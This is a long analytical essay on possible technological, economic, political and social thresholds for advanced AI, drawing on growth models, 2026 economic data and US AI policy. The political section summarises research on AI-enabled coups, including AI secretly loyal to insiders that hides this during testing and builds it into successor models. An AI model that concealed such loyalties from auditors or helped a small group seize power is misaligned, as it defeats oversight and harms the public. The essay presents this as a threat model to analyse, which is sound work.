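Robotics is much further behind. Cotra says companies make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but she and Lee agree that the robots aren't yet very useful. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Repairing a lithography machine would take far more skill.

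The number of robots matters as well as their ability. If companies made 10,000 humanoid robots this year, doubled production every year and never lost one to wear, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people, so even perfect robots might be too few by her median date of 2036. If production tripled every year, the total would be almost 300 million, which would probably be enough. Specialised machines would also reduce the number of humanoids required. Her forecast therefore requires either extremely fast, though not impossible, growth that starts soon, or some other technology to take the robots' place.

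### Which thresholds could feed themselves?

Most of these thresholds are points along a gradual improvement in AI, such as completing a 12-hour task, producing a twofold speed-up or breaking into a network, though each may matter. Research adequacy is another such point, because AI that could barely make progress alone would add little to what people were already doing with it.

A sharp rise in a measure doesn't prove feedback either. The Redwood researcher argues that task lengths on easily checked software are growing faster and faster because AI can notice its own mistakes and recover from them. In a simple model, an AI that makes an average of one mistake an hour, and fails if it doesn't catch it, has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 42 minutes. If it catches 90% of its mistakes, that length rises to about seven hours, and at 99% to 69 hours. Task length grows without limit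 as the AI steadily gets closer to catching every mistake, even with no feedback.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four ability measures it examined, but traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method can speed up progress once without starting a feedback loop in which each advance speeds up the next.

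A self-sustaining loop in software is most likely at research parity, which Cotra thinks would be like having millions of AI researchers where companies now have thousands. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much computing power the experiments need. METR's twofold speed-up shows that the loop exists, but the loop could still be too weak to sustain itself. A speed-up that rose from twofold to threefold and then fourfold, while computing power grew no faster than before, would be a better sign that it can. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

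Self-sufficiency is a tipping point in the strict sense. Suppose building one robot takes two years of robot labour, including its share of the mining, chipmaking and power. Without people, robots that last one year would each produce half a replacement and the population would die out, while robots that last four years would each produce two and it would grow. Lee's worry about repairs is therefore about whether robots would last long enough to cross this threshold. If there is even one essential step that no machine can do, robots can't produce any replacements once supplies run out. But while people do that step and repair the robots, production can grow quickly on either side of the threshold, so it wouldn't visibly jump when AI crossed it.

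### One technological threshold or two?

In Cotra's account, AI automates research first, which makes automating production much easier. Better AI would control existing robots more skilfully, learn factory work from fewer examples and perhaps invent tiny self-copying machines that make humanoid robots unnecessary. Automating research would then be the one decisive technological threshold, and its physical effects would follow after a delay.

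The delay could still be long. In April, Cotra gave intervals that put research parity at around 2030, and her median for self-sufficiency was some time before 2036. She may now expect both sooner, since she called METR's findings the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Lee thinks the physical threshold is probably half a century away, whatever happens in software. He sees two thresholds because factories, repairs and scattered physical jobs would slow even very intelligent AI.

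The evidence from late 2026 favours two thresholds for now. By METR's estimate, AI helped to roughly double the pace of progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic within about a year, while humanoid robots still weren't very useful. But the same gap would appear at this stage on either view, since Cotra doesn't expect the physical breakthroughs until after AI has taken over the research.

Cotra suggests tracking how many people the AI supply chain needs. If that number fell from tens of millions to thousands within a few years of research parity, the two thresholds would nearly coincide. Lee would track the number of humanoid robots, their cost, and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that machines were doing 99% of the work and people were still essential for the rest.

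## What would an economic threshold look like?

If machines did 99% of the world's work, the economy might be about seven times or about 700 times as large as today's, depending largely on whether the people who lost their old work could help with the remaining 1%. AI's abilities alone therefore don't determine when the economy crosses a threshold. Forecasters have proposed several quite different markers.

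### Five markers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give the most exact economic threshold in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They call growth explosive if world output in some year is at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. Using the earlier peak excludes rebounds after a disaster. They chose 30% because it is roughly ten times the current growth rate of rich economies. At that rate the world economy would double in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

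| Marker | What it measures | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth rises tenfold | What has happened | Depends on the starting rate |
| Output grows by 30% in a year | What has happened | May come very late |
| AI could do half of paid work | What AI can do | Employers may not use it |
| Half of people are permanently unemployable | What has happened, plus a forecast | Nobody can observe "permanently" |
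| Labour's share of income collapses | What has happened | Has causes other than AI |

Only Karnofsky's marker, half of paid work, is about what AI can do. Ord's example, half of all people being permanently unemployable, describes an effect, but nobody could know in the year it happened that those people would never work again. The unemployment rate would also be a poor guide, because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work.

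A threshold based on economic growth may come too late to warn of a catastrophe. Kokotajlo argues that people could lose control of AI before growth speeds up. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as expecting growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

### Workers that companies can build

A bakery that doubles its ovens but not its bakers will bake somewhat more bread, but not twice as much. Economies face the same limit because companies can order more machines but can't increase the total number of workers. Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard formula in which labour has 70% of the weight in production and machines 30%, so doubling the machines alone raises output by only about 23%.

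AI that could do people's work would remove this limit. Companies could invest part of what they produced in both machines and AI workers, and doubling both would double output. The larger output would then pay for the next doubling. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, growth passes 30% a year, even without any new inventions, if the computing power to replace one worker costs less than

$150,000 × *i*^(10/7)

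where *i* is the share of output that the economy invests. If *i* is 20%, a fairly ordinary figure, the limit is about $15,000. That was also their rough estimate of the cost in 2023, based on the price of chips and a guess at how much computing a human brain does.

If a brain does ten times as much computing as guessed, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The formula also leaves out wear and the cost of robots. But chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, and ten more years at that pace would cut the cost of an AI worker to one-sixteenth.

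New ideas would speed up growth further. Suppose that doubling everything companies can build multiplies output by 2^β, and let *r* be the return on research effort, as in the model of a software explosion but now for the whole economy. Growth keeps accelerating if

*r* + β > 1

While companies can build only machines, β is about 0.3. The research estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu use imply an *r* of about 0.32, so the sum is about 0.62. If AI could do all work, β would be about 1 and the sum about 1.32. The economy would pass a tipping point somewhere in between, when the sum exceeds 1. A software explosion on a fixed number of chips is harder to reach because it requires *r* alone to exceed 1.

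Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They considered nine objections, including regulation, which they thought unlikely to hold growth down for decades. England once banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and by the 1840s the government had given up. They still listed the strength of regulation and physical bottlenecks as open questions. Bottlenecks are now central to the debate over growth.

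### The last few tasks

Suppose that making a product takes ten tasks in equal amounts, and that 100 workers divide themselves evenly between them. AI then makes five of the tasks free. If the 50 people who did them move to the other five, each remaining task has 20 workers where it had ten, and output doubles. In general, if the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, a share *s* of them becomes free and workers move to the rest, then

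new output / old output = 1 / (1 − *s*)

Output doubles when half the tasks are free. It reaches ten times its original level when 90% are free, and 100 times at 99%. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law, and most of the gain comes as the last few percent of tasks become free.

Now suppose that AI takes over another 5% of all tasks every year. Output grows by 5% in the first year and 11% in the eleventh. In the 17th year, when the share of tasks that are free rises from 80% to 85%, growth reaches 33% and passes Erdil and Besiroglu's marker. It then reaches 50% in the 18th year and 100% in the 19th. There is no tipping point in this process, even though growth looks explosive on a chart. No task becomes free because another one did, and growth would stop if AI stopped taking over tasks.

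The date of such a "threshold" depends on how fast AI takes over tasks. If it took over only 1% of tasks a year, economic growth wouldn't pass 30% until AI was doing 96% of all tasks at no cost.

At 100%, the formula gives infinite output, which means only that something else has become the limit, perhaps land, energy or the number of chips. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI could supply only nine times as much work on each task as people do, even complete automation would raise output no more than about tenfold. They estimate that the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million human-equivalent workers.

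A few tasks might also never be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical work, which machines often find harder than reasoning. If machines can never do one essential physical task, people remain necessary however much computing power there is. People also remain necessary if machines can do the task but need a great deal of computing power for it, as long as computing power is limited.

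### Replacing one task with another

Real economies don't use tasks in fixed proportions. A hotel with free software can use more of it and get by with somewhat fewer receptionists. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. When proportions are fixed, σ is 0.

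For σ below 1, the gain when workers can move to any remaining task is

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(1/(1 − σ))

and when they can't move at all, it is

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is the free tasks' share of costs, which equals their share of tasks if all tasks start out equally expensive. The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level.

| Share free | σ = 0, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay |
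| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 2.7 | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 100 |

Easier substitution makes the gain in output larger for any given share of tasks automated, so large gains require less automation. With σ at 0.5 and mobile workers, output is ten times as large when AI has taken over about 68% of tasks, compared with 90% in the fixed-proportions case.

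*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the version in which workers stay where they are. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. The paper also considers free cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker does at a computer, which it takes to be a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, that would raise output by just under a fifth.

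That figure is low partly because the accountants and programmers stay idle. If they and their equipment could do any other job equally well, the gain would be nearly 80%. That is an upper limit, since an accountant can't do the work of a factory.

Nobody knows the right value of σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between machines and labour. If workers can move to the remaining tasks, automating half of all tasks would raise output about 3.5-fold at 0.45 and about 200-fold at 0.87. They warn that such numbers look too impressive, because no AI system would do an infinite amount of work.

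Historical evidence favours a low value. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". He notes in slides for a May 2026 talk that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors as in the early 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Computers and software still earn only a few per cent of American income. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet arrived.

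But none of those technologies could do nearly all human tasks, so we can infer little from the record about automating the last few per cent. Jones himself thinks growth may well accelerate, but he expects large gains only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

### A slow explosion

The calculations above treat the pace of automation as given. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation produces more ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. They run it in two ways:

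- AI continues the automation of the past 70 years. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075.
- Machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

Jones and Tonetti calculate a number, Φ, for the version in which people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Φ works like the loop gain in the microphone example, and growth explodes if it is above 1. Φ is 0.95 if AI continues past trends and 2.06 if every machine improves the way computers do. Even at 2.06, the explosion takes about 40 years.

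A tipping point and a 30% growth rate are therefore different thresholds. If Φ is below 1, growth settles in the end at

*g* = Φ × *n* / (1 − Φ)

where *n* is population growth. With *n* at 1%, a Φ of 0.95 gives 19% a year and a Φ of 0.97 gives 32%. An economy that never tips could therefore pass the 30% marker, though only after a very long time. An economy with a Φ of 2.06 has already tipped in this sense, but it starts out growing at about 4%.

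The weakest part of the model is its measurement of which tasks businesses have automated since 1950. Jones and Tonetti got this by asking ChatGPT, and they call the measurement "heroic". Their central calculation is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

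Critics object more to the timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in a newer version of Jones's fastest scenario. Other economists have found conditions under which bottlenecks matter less. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues show that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), companies use data to automate more tasks. More data or more machines alone bring only finite growth, but together they can produce runaway growth.

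*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. The two sides could settle part of it by watching how quickly AI takes over the tasks it is worst at, because progress on the tasks it already does well matters much less to growth.

### Wages

In the ten-task example, workers' pay rises until AI can do the last task. Nobody is paid for the free tasks, so all the income goes to the people who do the others. Pay doubles when half the tasks are free and rises tenfold when 90% are, so someone on $60,000 a year would earn $600,000. But an employer won't pay a person much more than the price of an AI system that does the same job. If that price were $15,000, pay would fall from $600,000 or more to about $15,000 once AI could do the last task, even though total output would not fall.

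Jones gives a milder example from today's jobs. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read the scans. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because their job involves much more than reading scans. Uber drivers are more vulnerable because a self-driving car does their whole job. Wages could therefore collapse in one occupation while rising in another, so the workforce would not cross an economic threshold all at once.

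*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines wages across the whole economy. It assumes that work consists of small tasks of varying complexity, and that technology automates increasingly complex ones. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task people can. In this model, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment in machines. Automation pushes people into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay, while additional machines make the remaining human work more valuable.

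Their scenarios differ mainly in two assumptions:

- If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever.
- If complexity has a limit, AI eventually does everything and wages collapse. They may start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment, because too many people then compete for the remaining work.

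In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, full automation takes 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first but collapse before automation is complete, so the wage threshold comes before the technological one. They also find that automating research could raise the returns to both workers and owners, while a shortage of land or anything else in fixed supply could make the fall in wages worse.

None of this necessarily means unemployment. People might keep working for much lower wages, and the marker of half of people being unemployable would then not be reached even though wages had collapsed.

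In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, labour's share of income falls to zero if machines eventually do everything. If people keep even a few essential tasks, their share eventually rises to 100%, because machines become so plentiful that they earn almost nothing. In an intermediate case, the share stays near its present level while growth accelerates. A collapse in labour's share would be strong evidence that AI was taking over nearly all work, but a stable share wouldn't show that AI was having no effect.

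### The American economy in late 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from the government's first estimate of 3.4% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Growth in a single quarter is a noisy measure, and it was about 4% in the second quarter of 2025 but 0.2% in the fourth.

AI accounts for part of the growth, mostly through construction and equipment. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports that in the first estimate, business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7% and investment in information-processing equipment rose at 37.4%. This equipment is probably 2% to 3% of the economy, so it would have added roughly 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points to the 3.4% growth rate. Consumer spending, which is about two thirds of the economy, grew at 3.8% and added about 2.5 points.

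The equipment figure includes ordinary office computers and leaves out the data-centre buildings. It also overstates what America produced, because many of the chips and servers come from abroad and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. In *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, Rainey (2026) notes that imports of AI goods held growth back and that data centres displaced house building. The net contribution of data-centre building was therefore probably well under a third of growth, though these figures don't give an exact share.

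Productivity is more relevant to automation. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, revised up from a first estimate of 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Average annual growth since 1947 is 2.2%. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% within the quarter, the fastest since 2020, but manufacturing productivity was slightly lower than a year earlier.

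The job market shows little sign that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. Economists at Goldman Sachs have yet to see a wave of AI layoffs, though they expect AI to displace more people after 2027 (Cameron, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). The bank has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI since May 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). American employers usually lay off more people than that in a single week. Goldman's analysis also found that data-centre construction had added 319,000 jobs, though many of those will end when construction finishes.

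*Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports about 1,200 layoffs attributed to AI in October, compared with an average of about 5,000 a month. These counts are poor evidence of AI's effect on jobs. They may include cuts that companies would have made anyway but blamed on AI, and they miss companies that stop hiring junior staff without laying anyone off. Young technology workers already have higher unemployment than the rest of their industry.

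Workers' share of income looks most like an economic threshold. American workers now earn less than half of GDP for the first time since 1929, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). But 50% is just one point in a longer decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' separate measure for nonfarm businesses fell to 52.7%, the lowest since 1947. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026), so the decline began long before today's AI.

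The early years of a large change could easily produce figures like these. If AI took over 1% of tasks a year, the fixed-proportions formula would give only about 1% of extra growth a year for the first decade. An increase of that size is hard to detect when a single revision can move the productivity estimate by 0.3 points. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues past trends, their three long-run futures, one of which is explosive, look the same for 75 years. Measured productivity may also lag because companies first have to reorganise, a pattern that *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes as a J-curve.

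Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario starts with income growing at 4.2% a year, but American nonfarm business output rose only 2.6% over the year to the third quarter, so AI was not yet improving the whole economy at the speed of the computer industry.

Erdil and Besiroglu's AI workers would run in data centres, so both the start of their growth loop and a costly mistake by investors would look like a building boom. Economists could tell the two apart by watching the industries that buy AI services. If hospitals, law firms and shipping companies produced much more per hour for several years running, their customers' spending could pay for the next round of data centres.

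## What would a political threshold look like?

AI could change who holds power even if the economy kept growing at its usual rate. Rulers, armies and security services rely on particular kinds of work, and AI would need to do only those kinds well to have this effect. A system that reads everyone's messages, or one that finds and attacks targets without an operator, may be useless for ordinary commercial work such as running a hotel.

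Three political changes might count as thresholds. Rulers might stop needing the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers. One state might gain an advantage that no other state could counter. Governments might begin to treat the most advanced AI as something they must control, which has arguably already happened in the United States.

### Rulers who need nobody

In August 1991, hardliners trying to take over the Soviet Union wanted an elite unit, the Alpha Group, to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this kind of check, even in established democracies. It describes three ways a very small group could seize power.

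| Route | What the AI must be able to do | Where people must have deployed it | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI openly loyal to a leader | Replace soldiers and officials | The armed forces and government, under one person's command | AI that refuses unlawful orders, and divided control |
| AI secretly loyal to insiders | Hide its loyalty during testing | Systems the state trusts, such as military robots | Independent audits and several suppliers |
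| Exclusive access to superhuman AI | Far outdo others at weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking | Inside a single AI project | Sharing access, and oversight of how insiders use it |

A secret loyalty could outlast the model that first had it, because AI that does AI research could build the same loyalty into its successors.

A leader wouldn't have to automate the whole army. Suppose a coup needs a share *m* of the country's armed strength to take part while the rest stays in barracks, and a share *a* consists of machines that obey the leader. The share of human forces that must still agree is

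(*m* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

If *m* is 30%, a leader with no such machines needs 30% of the human forces. When machines provide 20% of armed strength, the leader needs 12.5% of the human forces. When they provide 30%, the leader needs none, so the threshold comes while people still provide most of the armed strength.

The political threshold might come sooner than that, because soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win. In Granovetter's model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Obedient machines have a threshold of zero. If every soldier waits for ten others to move, a coup never starts, but ten machines could start it.

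Robots can't yet replace infantry, so this route is probably some way off. Watching a population depends less on robots, because much of the work is reading and listening. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, in a country of about 16 million people. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers if AI were good enough. At that rate, matching the secret police's staff would take less than 0.5% of those computers. The comparison is rough, and people would still have to make arrests.

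The safeguards are harder to adopt than the table suggests. An army may not want weapons that can refuse orders, and in a constitutional crisis people disagree about which orders are lawful. The Pentagon and Anthropic have already disagreed over who sets the limits. In early 2026, the Pentagon strongly criticized Anthropic for restricting military use of its AI, including for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The government then tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", an attempt that Lawfare calls legally dubious.

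Coups often fail or come undone because supporters change sides. AI that stayed loyal would remove that danger for a ruler, which is what could make this change irreversible. But until AI is self-sufficient, even such a ruler would need the people who run power stations and make chips. Those workers could strike, although organising a strike under constant surveillance would be very difficult. Rulers could therefore stop depending on soldiers years before they stopped depending on workers. (People might also lose influence gradually, without any coup.)

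An observer could count the people whose refusal would stop an unlawful order, and track whether that number falls as armies automate. The observer could also check what share of weapons one office can command, how many companies supply the AI, and whether outsiders have audited it for hidden loyalties.

### An advantage that rivals cannot answer

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". The case for expecting one from AI rests on how much a short lead is worth when progress is fast. If a leader's AI software doubles in efficiency every *d* months, and a rival follows the same path *L* months behind, the leader's software is better by a factor of

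2^(*L*/*d*)

With a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, a three-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of only 1.6. If an intelligence explosion cut the doubling time to half a month, the same lead would put it ahead by a factor of 64.

Better software doesn't guarantee victory over a nuclear power. Suppose the rival has 100 warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only 37% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it would need a 99.9% chance against each warhead. But the chances wouldn't be independent in a cyberattack on the rival's command system, which might disable everything at once or nothing. An AI system that could find submarines or break into the command system might be decisive even if it could do little else.

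One reply is that knowledge of AI spreads too quickly for anyone to stay ahead. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the lag of downloadable models at six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more to a military rival. Chip controls are meant to slow China down, but chips still get through. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang in December about chips reaching China through a company called Megaspeed, and that he said he had been unaware of it.

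These figures are good evidence that no country has a decisive advantage from the models now on sale. They are weaker evidence about models that companies keep to themselves, such as the one behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. They also come from a period in which each doubling took months. A leader whose progress suddenly accelerated could stop releasing models, leaving rivals less to copy.

The other reply is that a rival who saw the threshold coming might strike first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as attacks on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and think the threat could deter states from making such a bid.

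A state would be tempted to strike first if it expected to do better by fighting now than by waiting. Suppose it values what is at stake at 100, has a 50% chance of winning a war now, and would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 30 to it, so it does better by attacking if it expects its position to fall to 10 once its rival has superintelligence, and by waiting if it expects to keep 40. The political scientist Robert Powell showed that rapid shifts in power are more dangerous than slow ones, because during a slow shift the rising state can keep offering enough to make peace worthwhile. A sharp threshold would therefore make war more likely than gradual progress would.

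But a rival can only act before the threshold if it can tell that the threshold is near. METR's staff needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up its research, and a foreign government would have much less information. It might miss the threshold, or attack because of one that didn't exist. States also often decide not to attack. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve it.

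The end of that monopoly also shows that even a very large advantage can be temporary. The advantage would become irreversible only if the leader used it to stop others from catching up, by disarming them or controlling their supply of chips. Observers can already track the lead in months and compare it with how fast AI is improving. One sign that governments took the threshold seriously would be if they began to move data centres underground or doubted that their submarines could stay hidden.

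### Washington takes control

The American government's attitude to AI changed within a few months in 2026. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Mythos was exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that Trump couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

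Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The government had cited a possible way around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. According to the newsletter author okhodjaev, Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and publicly disagreed, but complied. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day.

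OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026, Lawfare) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, an argument Conner makes at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress). No single step amounts to licensing, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products overnight will probably treat a government request as an order. The government decides which models companies may release, when, and who gets early access, and it has not published its rules.

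The Center for American Progress is a critic of the administration and bases its argument mostly on two releases. But Hashim and colleagues, who write for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, also say the present approach in effect requires approval. The secrecy also matters for the first threshold. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other, which would be a mild version of the exclusive access that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar.

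The Trump administration still prefers agreements to regulation. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary, nonbinding White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump then put the director of national intelligence and the head of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In December, the companies agreed with the task force to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

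### The midterms and the bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. AI was a newly prominent issue, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that it seemed to decide votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The industry's campaign groups did poorly, and groups that favoured stricter safety rules did well. The election makes a law more likely, but it can't explain the government's change of direction, which began in the spring.

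By early December, Congress had three serious proposals before it. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Bill | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
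| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Possible limits on how fast AI abilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator require human oversight of AI development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It has one Republican backer, while the other two have none. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Trump signed it in June 2027, they would take effect in December 2028, after the next presidential election. Anthropic released two successive models two and a half months apart in the winter of 2025–26. At that pace, seven more generations would appear in those 18 months.

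### A tipping point or a policy?

Everything the American government has done so far could be undone quickly. The June controls lasted 18 days. As a Harvard Law Review essay recounts, Trump had repealed President Biden's executive order on AI after taking office, and in May 2025 his Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A future president could drop the 2026 framework just as easily.

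The same history suggests that the pressure for control comes from the technology more than from either party, since two administrations with opposite views on regulation both restricted models. Lawfare describes the June order as the first American export control on an AI model. But Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the Commerce Department had regulated model exports under Biden too, and that the Trump administration wasn't enforcing those controls when it imposed its own.

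Government control would count as a tipping point only if it reinforced itself. That could happen if inspectors found dangers that outsiders had missed, the findings alarmed voters, and Congress gave the inspectors more power. The accord's audits might start such a loop, but there is no evidence yet that they have. For now this looks like a reversible policy responding to a lasting pressure. The policy would be much harder to reverse if it were backed by a statute, a regulator with its own staff and budget, and a court ruling that upheld the regulator's powers.

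A loss of control may be harder to reverse than control itself. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes this point but argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The day after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released a downloadable model and advertised the model as available across borders. If open models are three months behind in general and six or seven in cybersecurity, withdrawing an American model keeps its abilities out of circulation for about that long. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American restrictions could also help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

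### The European Union and China

China began to control public AI services earlier, and since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before publicly offering chatbots that could influence opinion. The main concern was political content, not cyberattacks or loss of control. But China has let its companies publish model weights for anyone in the world to download, so it controls what its citizens can use more tightly than it controls the technology.

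The European Union acted through legislation, the AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. That cutoff is a chosen point on a continuous scale, and the European Commission can change it. In August 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce these rules, including by having a model restricted or withdrawn. The Act is harder to reverse than an executive order because amending it takes the agreement of the European Parliament and most member states. It can still be weakened, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI.

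The three governments started to control AI in different years and for different reasons, and none waited for AI that matched people at everything. The US government acted because of one ability, breaking into computers. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it had no agreed level at which that ability became too dangerous.

Observers can measure this kind of control better than the other two thresholds. They can count the releases a government delays or blocks and the evaluators it employs, and see whether companies ever release a model against its wishes. The best test of permanence in the United States will come when a new president takes office in January 2029 and decides whether to keep the system.

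## What would a social threshold look like?

A social threshold would be a point at which AI changes what people ordinarily do and expect of one another. AI might become the usual source of people's beliefs, a common partner in personal relationships, an accepted authority in decisions, or something that most people think has moral standing. Once millions of people shared such habits, nobody could revoke them the way a president can revoke an executive order in a day.

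Any of these changes might reinforce itself, because people copy one another and because skills and institutions decay when nobody uses them. The changes depend on habits and beliefs, so they could happen without a further technical advance or fail to happen despite one.

### How a minority can change a norm

The clearest experimental evidence that norms can tip comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs looked at a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. People saw only their own choice and their partner's, but every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added members who always used a different name.

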